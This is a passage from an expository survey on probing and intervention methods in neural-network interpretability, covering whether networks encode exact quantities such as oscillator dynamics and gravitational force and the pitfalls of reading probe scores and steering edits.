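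Let s be the list (x, v) of position and velocity. A 2 × 2 table of numbers A, which contains ω₀ and γ, turns s into its rate of change. Kantamneni and colleagues considered three methods of predicting the next s:

| Method | Prediction | Intermediate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear multistep | a weighted sum of several earlier states and their rates of change | AΔt |
| Taylor expansion | s + AΔt s + (AΔt)²s/2 + …, up to a fixed number of terms | powers of AΔt |
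| Matrix exponential | e^(AΔt) s | e^(AΔt) |

The matrix exponential is exact. Without damping, it gives

next x = cos(ω₀Δt) x + sin(ω₀Δt) v/ω₀

next v = −ω₀ sin(ω₀Δt) x + cos(ω₀Δt) v

Dividing the velocity by ω₀ makes this a rotation through the angle ω₀Δt, much like the rotation in modular addition. The other two methods are approximations that work only for short steps. With ω₀ = 1 and a weight released from rest at x = 1, a Taylor expansion up to the third power gives 0.875 after half a second, close to the true value of 0.878. After three seconds it gives −3.5, but the true value is −0.99.

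These are the results for motion without damping:

| Criterion | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best R² of a linear probe | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation between encoding and accuracy | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Largest share of variation in activations explained | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Share of networks that beat guessing after the replacement | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

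For the last row, the researchers replaced a layer's activations with values predicted from the intermediate alone. When the intermediate was the matrix exponential, 18 of the 25 networks still did better than always predicting the average. They also recalculated the activations for a different time step, and the two networks they report on changed their predictions roughly as the new step required. Changing ω₀ had a similar effect.

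The intermediates are mathematically related, so a network that held only the matrix exponential could still produce fairly high scores for the other two. Kantamneni and colleagues confirmed this with artificial activations made from the matrix exponential. They conclude that the networks probably use the matrix exponential method, though they do not rule out that the networks also use others.

One such method would be hard to distinguish from the matrix exponential. Without damping, the positions at three successive steps obey

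next x = 2 cos(ω₀Δt) × current x − previous x

and the velocities obey the same rule. A network could therefore predict both from the single number cos(ω₀Δt), without computing the rest of the matrix. Since this number is also an entry in the matrix exponential, the network might still pass all four tests to some degree. The results thus support an exact relation with a parameter that the network infers, but not necessarily the formula that the researchers had in mind.

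The networks also predicted the motion well for values of ω₀ above and below the training range, which is further evidence that they had not memorised a set of curves. Their numerical accuracy was limited, however. One of the better networks had a mean squared error of 0.00035, or a typical error of about 0.02, for starting positions between −1 and 1. So a network's answers may be approximate even if it has learned the exact form of a relation.

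The evidence was much weaker for damped motion. The matrix exponential explained at most 16% of the variation in the activations, and the paper reports no intervention result. The data were all noise-free and the networks were very small, so the finding may not apply to larger models or real measurements.

### Orbits and the law of gravitation

Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions by assuming they move in ellipses, but his rules did not give the forces on them. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation gives both the positions and the forces. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a transformer trained to predict orbits had learned anything like Newton's law.

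"What Has a Foundation Model Found?" (Vafa et al., 2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the positions of the planets and their sun, step by step. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. The paper then trained the model further on small sets of examples for other tasks. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should need few examples to learn another quantity that depends on the same masses, positions and velocities. The further training therefore tests whether the network uses one relation for several tasks, as it could use the factor 2.54 to convert inches to centimetres and centimetres to inches.

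One task was to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues gave the network the true forces at 1% of the points in our own solar system, and its predictions at the other points were poor. They next trained it to predict the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems. To summarise its predictions, they used *symbolic regression*, a program that searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. For five different samples of solar systems, it found five different formulas:

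| Source | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Sample 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of these formulas do not contain the distance. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities learned the forces well, and symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from its predictions in every sample. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer relies on task-specific rules of thumb.

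The comparison is somewhat unfair because the transformer never received the masses. A planet's acceleration is F/m₁ = Gm₂/r², so its mass cancels out, and a heavy planet and a light one can follow the same orbit even though the forces on them differ. In principle, the network could infer a planet's mass from the small movement of its sun. But a planet like Jupiter moves a star like the Sun by only about 0.005 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun), and the network received positions in increments of about 0.014 units. Even a network that had learned Newton's law perfectly might therefore be unable to determine the force. Predicting the acceleration instead of the force would avoid this problem.

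However, the missing masses do not fully explain the network's failure. A network that had learned the law but could not infer the planet's mass should still have predicted forces that fell with the square of the distance. The strange formulas should not be taken literally either, since symbolic regression always returns some formula. When it returns one that depends only on a planet's mass, which the network could barely infer, the predictions most likely follow no simple law.

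One could also object that the original network represented the acceleration in some form that further training failed to use. Vafa and colleagues did not look for such a representation in the network's activations. They argue that a probe might find several quantities there without showing which ones the network uses. Their test measures whether the network can readily apply what it has learned to a new task, which is close to Gallistel's requirement that many computations be able to use the same stored quantity.

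In a simpler experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained networks on sequences of moves along a line with five positions. Each move was one step left, one step right or no step, so the input fully determined the current position. They then assigned each position a label of 0 or 1 at random and trained the networks further on a few labelled sequences.

A network that had learned to track the position should give the same label to any two sequences that end in the same place. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.48 for this consistency, compared with 0.27 for a transformer without the earlier training. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, scored 0.78. The networks were also more likely to confuse positions that allowed the same moves, such as the three in the middle of the line. All of them had chosen legal moves in the original task, but this was easy because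 staying in place is legal everywhere.

Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravitation from another network trained on orbits, whose design they had adapted for the purpose. The transformer's failure therefore doesn't show that orbits contain too little information to find the law. A general-purpose network can predict positions very accurately without the law, and training on positions alone did little to make the transformer represent the force.

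## What a probe's score does not show

A good probe score does not show that the network uses the quantity. The score may also be good only because the probe memorised its answers or read something correlated with the quantity.

### Memorised labels

A linear probe of 4,096 activations has 4,097 adjustable values, so it can generally fit the labels of 1,000 training numbers perfectly, even if the labels are random. Only its score on held-out numbers is informative.

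In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how well probes can memorise. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model, for each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. For comparison, they set up a *control task*, in which each word is given a random part of speech that stays the same wherever the word occurs. "Dog", for example, might be a preposition in every sentence. A probe can get these right only by memorising each word's label. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

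| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The four probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the large MLP could also memorise random labels for most words, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. It also often mislabelled words such as "Systems" in a company's name as plural proper nouns. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it was combining two separate clues, the final "s" and the signs of a proper noun, in a way that the linear probe could not.

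A control task assigns labels at random, so no probe can learn to predict the labels of held-out numbers from those of other numbers. Control tasks are more useful for dates associated with names, because parts of names recur. A researcher could assign each surname a random year and test how well a probe predicts that year for people with the same surname who were not in its training data.

A test with random labels does not always measure memorising. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) probed a model for the nationality that a prompt had assigned to it, and reports a selectivity of 0.469, which is the probe's accuracy (0.968) minus its accuracy with shuffled labels (0.499). But if the labels are shuffled one example at a time, even a probe that memorises everything will do no better than guessing on new examples. The selectivity figure therefore shows that the probe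 beat chance but does not rule out that it could memorise.

Control tasks also have critics. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object that memorising words is part of knowing a language, so a probe should not be penalised for it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own probe scored 74% on a control task, which made it look the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations contain no information about the random labels. Activations usually identify the word, and in a control task the word determines the label.

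### Counting the bits a probe needs

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with a measure that also accounts for the effort needed to achieve that accuracy. They imagine a sender who has the activations and the labels, and a receiver who has only the activations. The measure is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit all the labels.

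In one version, the sender transmits the first t₁ labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each if there are K possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels and use it to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits. Before each further block, they retrain the probe on all the labels sent so far. The total is

t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p

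where the sum covers all the labels after the first t₁.

Without a probe, encoding the last digits of 1,000 numbers takes 3.32 bits per digit. If a probe trained on one set of activations needs 100 examples before it gives every correct digit a probability of 0.9, the remaining 900 digits take 0.15 bits each, and the total is about 470 bits. If a probe trained on another set needs 500 examples to get that far, the total is about 1,740 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the digits are much easier to learn from the first set of activations.

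At ELMo's input layer, a large MLP was more accurate on the control labels (96.3%) than on the real parts of speech (93.7%), but the real labels took 173,000 bits to transmit, compared with 302,000 for the control labels. Across ten probes of different sizes and depths at this layer, accuracy was higher on the control labels in eight cases, while description length was shorter for the real labels in all ten.

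### Quantities already in the input

When a prompt contains the number 347, a probe that recovers it from layer 20 may show only that the network has passed it on. Pimentel and colleagues turn this into a general argument. They measure what the activations R reveal about a property T by their *mutual information*:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property T in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations R are known. The difference, I(T; R), is the information the activations contain about the property. Since the network computes R from the sentence S, I(T; R) cannot be larger than I(T; S). If different sentences always produce different activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about the property as the sentence did.

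The argument also applies to facts that a model recalls from training. A full name usually identifies one person, and therefore one year of birth. So the name already contains the year in the technical sense, even though a decoder would need a biographical dictionary to extract it. A trained network makes the year easier to extract, so a simple probe can estimate it even for people who were not in the probe's training data.

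Pimentel and colleagues accept that ease of extraction matters and that researchers need a better definition of it. They recommend measuring information with the most accurate probe available, however complex. A simple probe or a short description length is more relevant when the question is whether a network stores a quantity in a form its later layers can easily use.

A researcher can check what the network contributed by fitting the same probe to the raw input. A three-digit number with digits a, b and c has the value 100a + 10b + c, so if a model splits numbers into one token per digit, a linear probe on the input digits is already perfect. A perfect score on Mistral-7B, which splits numbers this way, might show only that the model had copied the digits to the last token. This explanation does not apply to Llama 3, which represents 347 as a single token.

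It also helps to compare a probe's score with its score on an untrained network. In *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a three-layer probe on 80% of the whole numbers in a range and tested it on the rest. The table gives the typical (root mean squared) error for several kinds of embedding. BERT is a transformer from 2018, and the character network reads a number one digit at a time.

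| Embedding | 0 to 99 | 0 to 999 | 0 to 9,999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vector for each number | 29.9 | 293 | 2,883 |
| BERT | 3.2 | 29 | 432 |
| GloVe | 2.2 | 14 | 174 |
| ELMo | 2.4 | 13 | 62 |
| Character network with random weights | 2.6 | 10 | 44 |

BERT seems to encode a number's size well when compared with random vectors, but for numbers up to 999 or 9,999, an untrained character network did better than all three trained models. The character network's design keeps the digits in order, and the probe can learn to work out the number from them. BERT splits numbers into pieces that may have little to do with the number's size.

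A stricter test compares a trained network with a copy that has random weights. When Voita and Titov randomised every layer of ELMo above the first, a probe's accuracy on parts of speech fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, although the description length rose by about half. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that such comparisons should be routine. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead fish. In the paper's own example, a probe on a BERT with random weights could predict better than chance whether sentences about films were positive or negative. The paper also suggests comparing the trained network with partly trained networks and networks with only some layers randomised, to help show which part of the training or design made the difference.

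Some recent studies compare their probes with classifiers that use only the text. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe was 98.2% accurate at recognising questions about events after a model's training cutoff. A classifier using only text features reached 95.2%, because the questions usually mentioned a year. The paper therefore treats the result as a check on the set-up, not as evidence about the model's internal workings.

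### Quantities that vary together

A probe can also score well by reading something correlated with the quantity, such as the length of a number instead of its value. Researchers can detect this by testing the probe on cases where the two are not correlated.

At the first layer of LLaMA-2-7B, Zhu and colleagues' probe mostly reflected how many digits a number had. Testing the probe on numbers with the same number of digits reveals this. A probe that detects only the digit count gives the same estimate for every number from 1,000 to 9,999, so its R² on those numbers is at most zero. It also gives very different estimates for 998 and 1,002.

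**Word frequency.** Small numbers are generally more common in text than large ones, so a probe that appears to read size could be reading rarity. Round numbers help to separate the two. If 1,000 is more common than 970 in the training text, a probe that reads rarity will rank 970 as the larger number. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used a similar test for probes that predict which capabilities a question calls for. On 220 questions with misleading wording, probes on Llama 3.1 8B were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for three classifiers given only the text. The probes could still have relied on a cue that all three classifiers missed.

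**Position in the text.** *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether activations copied from a point in a model's written reasoning would lead it to the right answer. Activations from earlier points succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To rule this out, the researchers trained a second set of probes with the labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 original probes in the main analysis did better than these controls. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), which probed for types of reasoning step, instead divided the text into five stretches and scored the probes separately in each. An equivalent check on a probe for character count would compare lines with the same number of tokens but different numbers of characters.

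If a recurrent network processes temperature readings that rise steadily over 1,000 steps, and the activation of one unit also drifts upwards for an unrelated reason, a probe can predict the temperature from that unit almost perfectly. Holding out random steps does not reveal the problem, because step 500 lies between steps 499 and 501, which the probe was trained on. Researchers should hold out whole sequences, including some in which the temperature falls, because a probe that relies on the drift will predict a rise in those too.

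### Values outside the training range

If the test numbers lie among the training numbers, a probe can succeed by interpolating between neighbours. In a network where each unit is active for only about 20 consecutive numbers, a probe can read 347 when only that number is held out, because it has learned suitable weights from 345 and 349. If everything from 300 to 399 is held out, most of the units for those numbers are inactive throughout the probe's training, so the probe cannot learn how to weight them. If the network instead encodes all numbers along one direction, the same weights work inside the gap. Holding out an interval therefore distinguishes a common scale from a collection of local codes, as in Barenholtz's tests, which held out whole continents and historical periods.

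Predicting numbers beyond both ends of the training range is harder still. Wallace and colleagues trained probes on numbers from −500 to 500 and tested them on numbers from −2,000 to 2,000. The predictions were accurate inside the training range but failed outside it. With BERT's embeddings, they usually stayed near the highest training value, and with another set of word embeddings they mostly fell as the numbers rose.

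In another task, a probe had to pick the largest of five numbers from their embeddings. When the training and test numbers both came from 0 to 99, it was right 95% of the time with BERT and 90% with GloVe. When it was trained on 0 to 150 and tested on 151 to 160, it was right only 35% of the time with BERT and 19% with GloVe, where guessing would score 20%. A claim based on the first result should therefore state the range. The second result does not show that the embeddings lack the larger values, because the probe may be unable to extrapolate.

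### Scores that are too low

In one test by Wallace and colleagues, a probe failed to recover information that was certainly present in its input. They used each number's value, on a logarithmic scale, as its embedding, but their three-layer probe had a typical error of 276 for numbers up to 9,999, six times its error with the untrained character network. The team had trouble training the probe on these inputs, although the simpler logarithmic probe described earlier would have fitted them almost exactly.

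A probe can also be too simple to read out what the network stores. For numbers up to 999 in BERT, a linear probe had a typical error of 64, compared with 29 for the three-layer probe. Similarly, the sinusoidal probe succeeded where linear probes had given only rough values. A probe may also score poorly because the researcher applied it at a layer where the model has not yet combined the number's tokens, or to a token that comes before the number's last digit.

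Too little training data also lowers a probe's score. Pimentel and colleagues compared how much information BERT's activations and fixed word embeddings contain about parts of speech. In theory, BERT's activations contain at least as much, because they identify the word. Yet the estimates for BERT were lower in six of eleven languages, which Pimentel and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of training probes on limited data. If a probe's score is still rising as the researcher adds examples, the final score underestimates what the activations contain. Barez and colleagues' list of improper uses of probes includes concluding from a low score that a property is absent.

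### What a claim of exact encoding should report

Barez and colleagues recommend that probing studies report control tasks, use the simplest adequate probe, show results for all layers and repeat the analysis with different random seeds and data splits. They also ask researchers to distinguish encoding from use and to test use by intervention. A claim that a network encodes a quantity exactly needs several more results:

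- the range and resolution tested, and the share of held-out values that the probe recovers without error, since R² can be nearly perfect when almost every value is wrong;
- the same share for a probe of the raw input and for a copy of the network with random weights;
- results on test data that separate the quantity from its likely correlates;
- results for whole intervals of values missing from the probe's training, both inside and outside its range;
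- the number of layers, token positions and types of probe that the researchers tried, with a final score on data they did not use to choose among them.

The more attempts a researcher makes, the more likely one is to succeed by chance. If a researcher tests 32 layers that contain nothing relevant, and each has an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 81%.

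Comparisons with a baseline also need a margin of error. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) probed a model for its sensitivity to misleading shortcuts in physics questions. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1, the probe scored 0.11 higher than a classifier based on the words of the question. It scored 0.033 higher than a simple measure of the model's uncertainty, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from −0.074 to 0.141, so the probe may not be better than that measure.

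## Testing whether the network uses the quantity a probe finds

A probe could pass every test in the last section even if the network doesn't use the quantity the probe reads. To test whether the network uses it, a researcher changes the activations so that the probe reads a different value, then checks whether the output changes accordingly. The earlier example of moving Ada Lovelace's birth year from 1815 to 1780 was a test of this kind.

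### The smallest change that moves a linear probe

Let h be the list of activations and w the list of a linear probe's weights. Many changes to h would give the probe the same new reading. The smallest is

h′ = h + (new − old) × w / ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. If the weights are (3, 4), then ‖w‖² is 25, and raising the reading by 10 means adding 10 × (3, 4)/25 = (1.2, 1.6). The reading rises by 3 × 1.2 + 4 × 1.6 = 10, as intended. A change at right angles to w would not affect the reading, so including one would only make the edit larger. For a circular probe, the researcher has to change two readings together, the cosine and the sine of the new angle.

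### An exact probe that gives the wrong direction

Suppose a layer has two units with activations (f + n, n), where f is the quantity and n is a nuisance, such as an effect of prompt length. A probe with weights (1, −1) subtracts the second activation from the first and recovers f exactly. Suppose also that the later layers read only the first unit.

If f is 10 and n is 3, the activations are (13, 3). To raise the reading from 10 to 12, the formula adds 2 × (1, −1)/2 = (1, −1), which gives (14, 2). The probe now reads 12, but the value the network uses has risen by only 1. A real increase of 2 in f would have produced (15, 3).

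The second unit contains no information about f. The probe gives it a weight of −1 only because this cancels the nuisance in the first unit. A probe's weights therefore show how to read a quantity from the activations, but they may not point in the direction the activations move when the quantity changes.

The mismatch can be much worse. If the activations are (f + n, n/100), a probe with weights (1, −100) still reads f exactly. But moving the activations along those weights until the reading rises by 2 raises the first unit by only 0.0002. The output would hardly change, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network does not use f.

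### Removing a quantity or copying it from another input

A researcher can also remove a value instead of changing it. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict a property of each word from BERT's activations, then deleted the directions the classifier used. They repeated this with new classifiers on what was left until the classifiers did no better than always naming the most common class. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word.

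Deleting many directions can do damage whatever they contain, so they compared each result with the deletion of the same number of random directions. These are some of the results when BERT could see the word it had to predict:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Words right, nothing removed | Words right, random directions removed | Words right, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 94.1% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
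| Type of name, such as person or place | 93.5% | 94.0% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Probes could read the phrase boundaries well, but removing the boundaries did not make the network worse at predicting words. Across six properties, a probe's accuracy barely correlated with the property's importance for predicting words. To check that they had not removed too much, Elazar and colleagues gave the deleted property back as an extra input and retrained the output layer. This brought word-prediction accuracy back to at least 92% for every property except grammatical relations. For that property, they had deleted 738 directions, and accuracy recovered from 7% to only 74%.

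Removing a quantity is a weaker test than replacing it with another value. If a model can no longer add after the directions that encode 47 are deleted, it must have used something in those directions, but it may have used only the fact that the number was between 40 and 50. Replacing 47 with 48 is a stronger test because the sum should increase by 1 if the model uses the exact value.

Researchers can also copy activations from another input, as Zhu and colleagues did with single digits. The copied values are ones that the network really produces, but copying a whole layer transfers everything else about the other input too. A compromise is to copy only the component along one direction v, scaled to length 1:

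h′ = h + (v·h_source − v·h) × v

Here v·h is the sum of the activations weighted by v. The direction v can come from a probe or from *distributed alignment search*, which starts with a random direction or rotation and adjusts it by gradient descent until copying produces the intended outputs.

### Why an unpenalised probe may fail the test

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied how the way a researcher fits a probe affects the outcome of an intervention. They measured failure by the *intervention loss*:

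intervention loss = average of ‖output after the edit − g(f + δ)‖²

Here f is the original value, δ is the intended change, and g gives the correct output for any value. A loss of zero means every edit had exactly the right effect. The measure requires a setting in which g is known, and they used two such settings.

The first was a small transformer that earlier researchers had trained on an artificial process with three hidden states. At each step the process may change state, and it emits one of three symbols. The best possible predictor tracks the probabilities of the three states and uses them to calculate the correct probabilities for the next symbol. Emneby and colleagues fitted probes for the three state probabilities on all 9,840 sequences of one to eight symbols. They then used the earlier steering formula, extended to several quantities, to steer the network towards 496 other sets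 of state probabilities.

The second was Llama-2-7B, with 8,000 prompts about people born between 1900 and 1999. Each prompt ended in "was born in 19", so the next token gave the decade. They averaged the ten digits, weighted by the model's probabilities, to get an expected decade between 0 and 9. They then replaced one person's component along the probe's direction with that of another person, the source, and compared the new expected decade with the source's true decade.

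| Network | Direction | Probe's squared error | Intervention loss | Variance of the activations along the direction | Angle to the direction from alignment search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | unpenalised probe | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer | ridge probe | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer | alignment search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
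| Llama-2-7B | unpenalised probe | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | ridge probe | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | alignment search | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

In both networks, editing with the probe that read the quantity best had almost no effect on the output. In Llama, the loss was 13.7 with or without the edit.

The explanation starts from the *principal components* of the activations, a set of perpendicular directions along which the activations vary independently of one another, in the sense of having no correlation. For each component, the ridge formula given earlier becomes, with N examples,

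weight = c / (s² + λ/N)

where c is the covariance between the quantity and the activations along that component, s² is their variance along it, and λ is the penalty. Without a penalty, the weight is c/s².

A component unrelated to the quantity will still have a small covariance with it by chance. If the quantity has a standard deviation of 1 and the component has a standard deviation of s, this covariance is typically about s/√N over N examples, so the unpenalised weight is about 1/(s√N). With 8,000 examples, the weight is about 0.011 for a component with a standard deviation of 1, and about 11 for one with a standard deviation of 0.001. Either component typically changes the probe's reading by only about 0.011, so the error stays small. But the second component gets a thousand times the weight, and the weights determine the direction of the edit. With a penalty of λ = 10,000, the value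 used for Llama, the two weights fall to about 0.005 and 0.000009.

Testing on new examples does not always reveal the problem. When Emneby and colleagues held out a fifth of the Llama data, the unpenalised probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the ridge probe's error stayed near 0.28. But in the small transformer, the unpenalised probe had about a tenth of the ridge probe's error on held-out sequences, and steering with it still did nothing. A single component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 91.5% of the unpenalised probe's squared weight. The main fit used every possible sequence, so sampling noise cannot explain this, and the paper does not identify the source of the covariance.

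The penalty can be too large. In the two-unit example, if f and n are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, an edit that moves the probe's reading by 2 should also move the first unit by 2. It moves that unit by 1 with no penalty, by 2 when λ/N is 0.32, and by 4 when λ/N is 1. The penalty turns the edit towards the first unit, but it also shrinks the probe's weights, so the formula makes a larger edit. In both real networks, the intervention loss fell and then rose as the penalty grew. Emneby and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the penalty that gives the lowest intervention loss. The final test then needs fresh inputs, because the outputs on the earlier inputs were used to choose the penalty.

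The results for Llama are also far from exact. A loss of 7.1 corresponds to a typical error of 2.7 decades. If the birth decades were evenly spread, a model that always answered with the middle of the century would have a loss of 8.25. Emneby and colleagues report that individual answers mostly moved in the expected direction after edits made with the ridge probe. This finding agrees with earlier experiments in which Heinzerling and Inui shifted recalled birth years, but it is not evidence about single years.

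The study covers one language model and only probes that predict a continuous value, so it does not show whether logistic probes have the same weakness. Its theory explains why an unpenalised probe is likely to point in a useless direction, but does not guarantee that a ridge probe will find the direction the network uses.

### Features that the probe reads and features that drive the answer

A direction that affects the output may still combine parts that the network uses with parts that it ignores. In the two-unit example, the probe reads both units but the network reads only one. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tried to separate such parts in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Their probe predicts whether a statement is true, rather than predicting a quantity. The model had to answer "True" or "False" after an instruction to deceive.

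They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that describes each list of activations as a sum of a few features out of 16,384. Each feature i has a direction dᵢ and a strength aᵢ. The team ranked the features in two ways:

importance to the probe = |w·dᵢ|

importance to the answer = average of |∂M/∂aᵢ|

M is the model's score for "True" minus its score for "False", so the second measure is how steeply M changes with the feature's strength. The two rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200.

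Tiwari and colleagues then removed sets of 16 features by subtracting each feature's strength times its direction from the activations. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed the model's answer for about 12% of statements, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random features. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's own reading more, by 24% compared with 5% for the shared features. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the changed answers did not come from a general breakdown.

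Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18% of answers, so the direction as a whole did matter. Removing a set of features chosen by both their alignment with the probe and their strength changed almost as many, 17.6%. A probe can help find the features that matter, but its weights alone are a poor guide to them.

The difference between the groups was smaller when the team ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, at 12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones. The results come from one layer of one model. In one test of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way, so removing features pushed the model towards "False" whether or not the statement was true. A comparable result for a quantity would show only that the answer had become larger or smaller.

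### Activations outside their normal range

An edit can also change the output in the right way through a route the network does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues described an illusion of this kind in 2024, and *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) discusses it. Suppose one unit always equals f, but no later layer uses it. Another unit is 0 for every real input, but increasing it would increase the output.

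If f is 0 in the original input and 10 in the source, copying the component along the direction halfway between the two units changes the activations from (0, 0) to (5, 5). The output rises with the second unit, in proportion to the source's f. The edit therefore seems to show that the network uses the first unit, even though that unit has no effect on anything. Copying from a real input does not prevent this error, because the resulting combination (5, 5) never occurs naturally.

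Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation may also extend partly into directions that later layers ignore, so an edit that uses such directions is not necessarily misleading. Both sides can be right, and a researcher can distinguish the cases by comparing the edited activations with those that real inputs produce and by testing each part of the edit separately. In this example, changing only the unit that normally varies would have no effect.

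### Backup paths

When an edit has no effect, another part of the network may have restored the answer. *Parasite Features* cites earlier evidence that language models can compensate for missing components. Elazar and colleagues found signs that BERT recovers deleted information. When they deleted part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers could still read it, with accuracy only 6 to 13 percentage points lower than usual. When they deleted it from the later layers, accuracy fell by 17 to 46 points.

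The deletion removed only what a linear classifier could find, so the later layers may have recovered the property from information stored non-linearly or from neighbouring words. Correct answers after the deletion therefore do not show that the model ignores the property. A researcher can fit a new probe to the later layers to check whether the old value has returned, and can repeat the deletion in several layers and at several tokens.

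### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

Researchers use alignment search to test a broader claim than they would with a single probe. They look for a map between a network's activations and the variables of an algorithm, such as the carried 1 in school addition. If copying the activations for a variable from a run on one input into a run on another always has the effect the algorithm predicts, they call the algorithm a *causal abstraction* of the network.

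Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this condition can always be met if the map can take any form. They assume that the network solves the task and has enough units, that different inputs always give different activations, and that some state of each layer can produce every possible output. The map itself can then identify the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's output after the change, and put the layer into a state that produces this output.

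Their experiments show that training can find such maps. One task was to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The proposed algorithm fitted Pythia models perfectly under a flexible non-linear map, even when the models had random weights and could not do the task. Linear maps gave a nearly perfect fit for the largest model only after that model was fully trained.

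Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting. A map they trained on some names failed when tested on others. Maps for quantities therefore need the same two checks as probes: testing on numbers held out from the fitting, and comparison with a copy of the network that has random weights.

Another reply is to accept that the claim depends on the map. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) define what it means for a network to implement an algorithm relative to a chosen class of maps, such as linear ones. They also adopt three conditions for part of a system to represent a property: the part carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the part can misrepresent the property. The last condition is useful for probes because, when a state is wrong in an unedited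 network, the output should contain a matching mistake.

Restricting the map to linear functions does not remove the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues looked for the carried 1 in Llama 3.1 8B. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 does not, so copying "no carry" from the second sum to the first should change 91 to 81. Copying was unreliable when they only rotated the activations, but it worked much better when they added a linear map on just two dimensions.

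They then moved the activations to points throughout this two-dimensional plane. One direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, while moving along a perpendicular direction raised or lowered the answer by 10. All the original sums lay in a region where the answer did not change. The learned map had combined the two directions, so copying the carry pushed the activations along the direction that changed the answer. In further tests, the same method could use the carry to change answers by amounts other than 10, which carrying would not explain.

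Deleting the whole plane reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The plane may matter more than this drop suggests, since other paths could compensate for its loss, but the result fits Kantamneni and Tegmark's account, in which rotation adds two numbers without a separate carry. The result also shows why copying and removal are more informative together than alone.

An advantage of basing an edit on an ordinary probe is that the researcher fits the probe to the values, not to the network's outputs, so the fitting does not select for a link between a readable direction and one that steers the answer. *Parasite Features* points out that the two may still coincide by chance. Choosing the best of many probes by their effects makes this more likely.

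### Results that would show the use of an exact value

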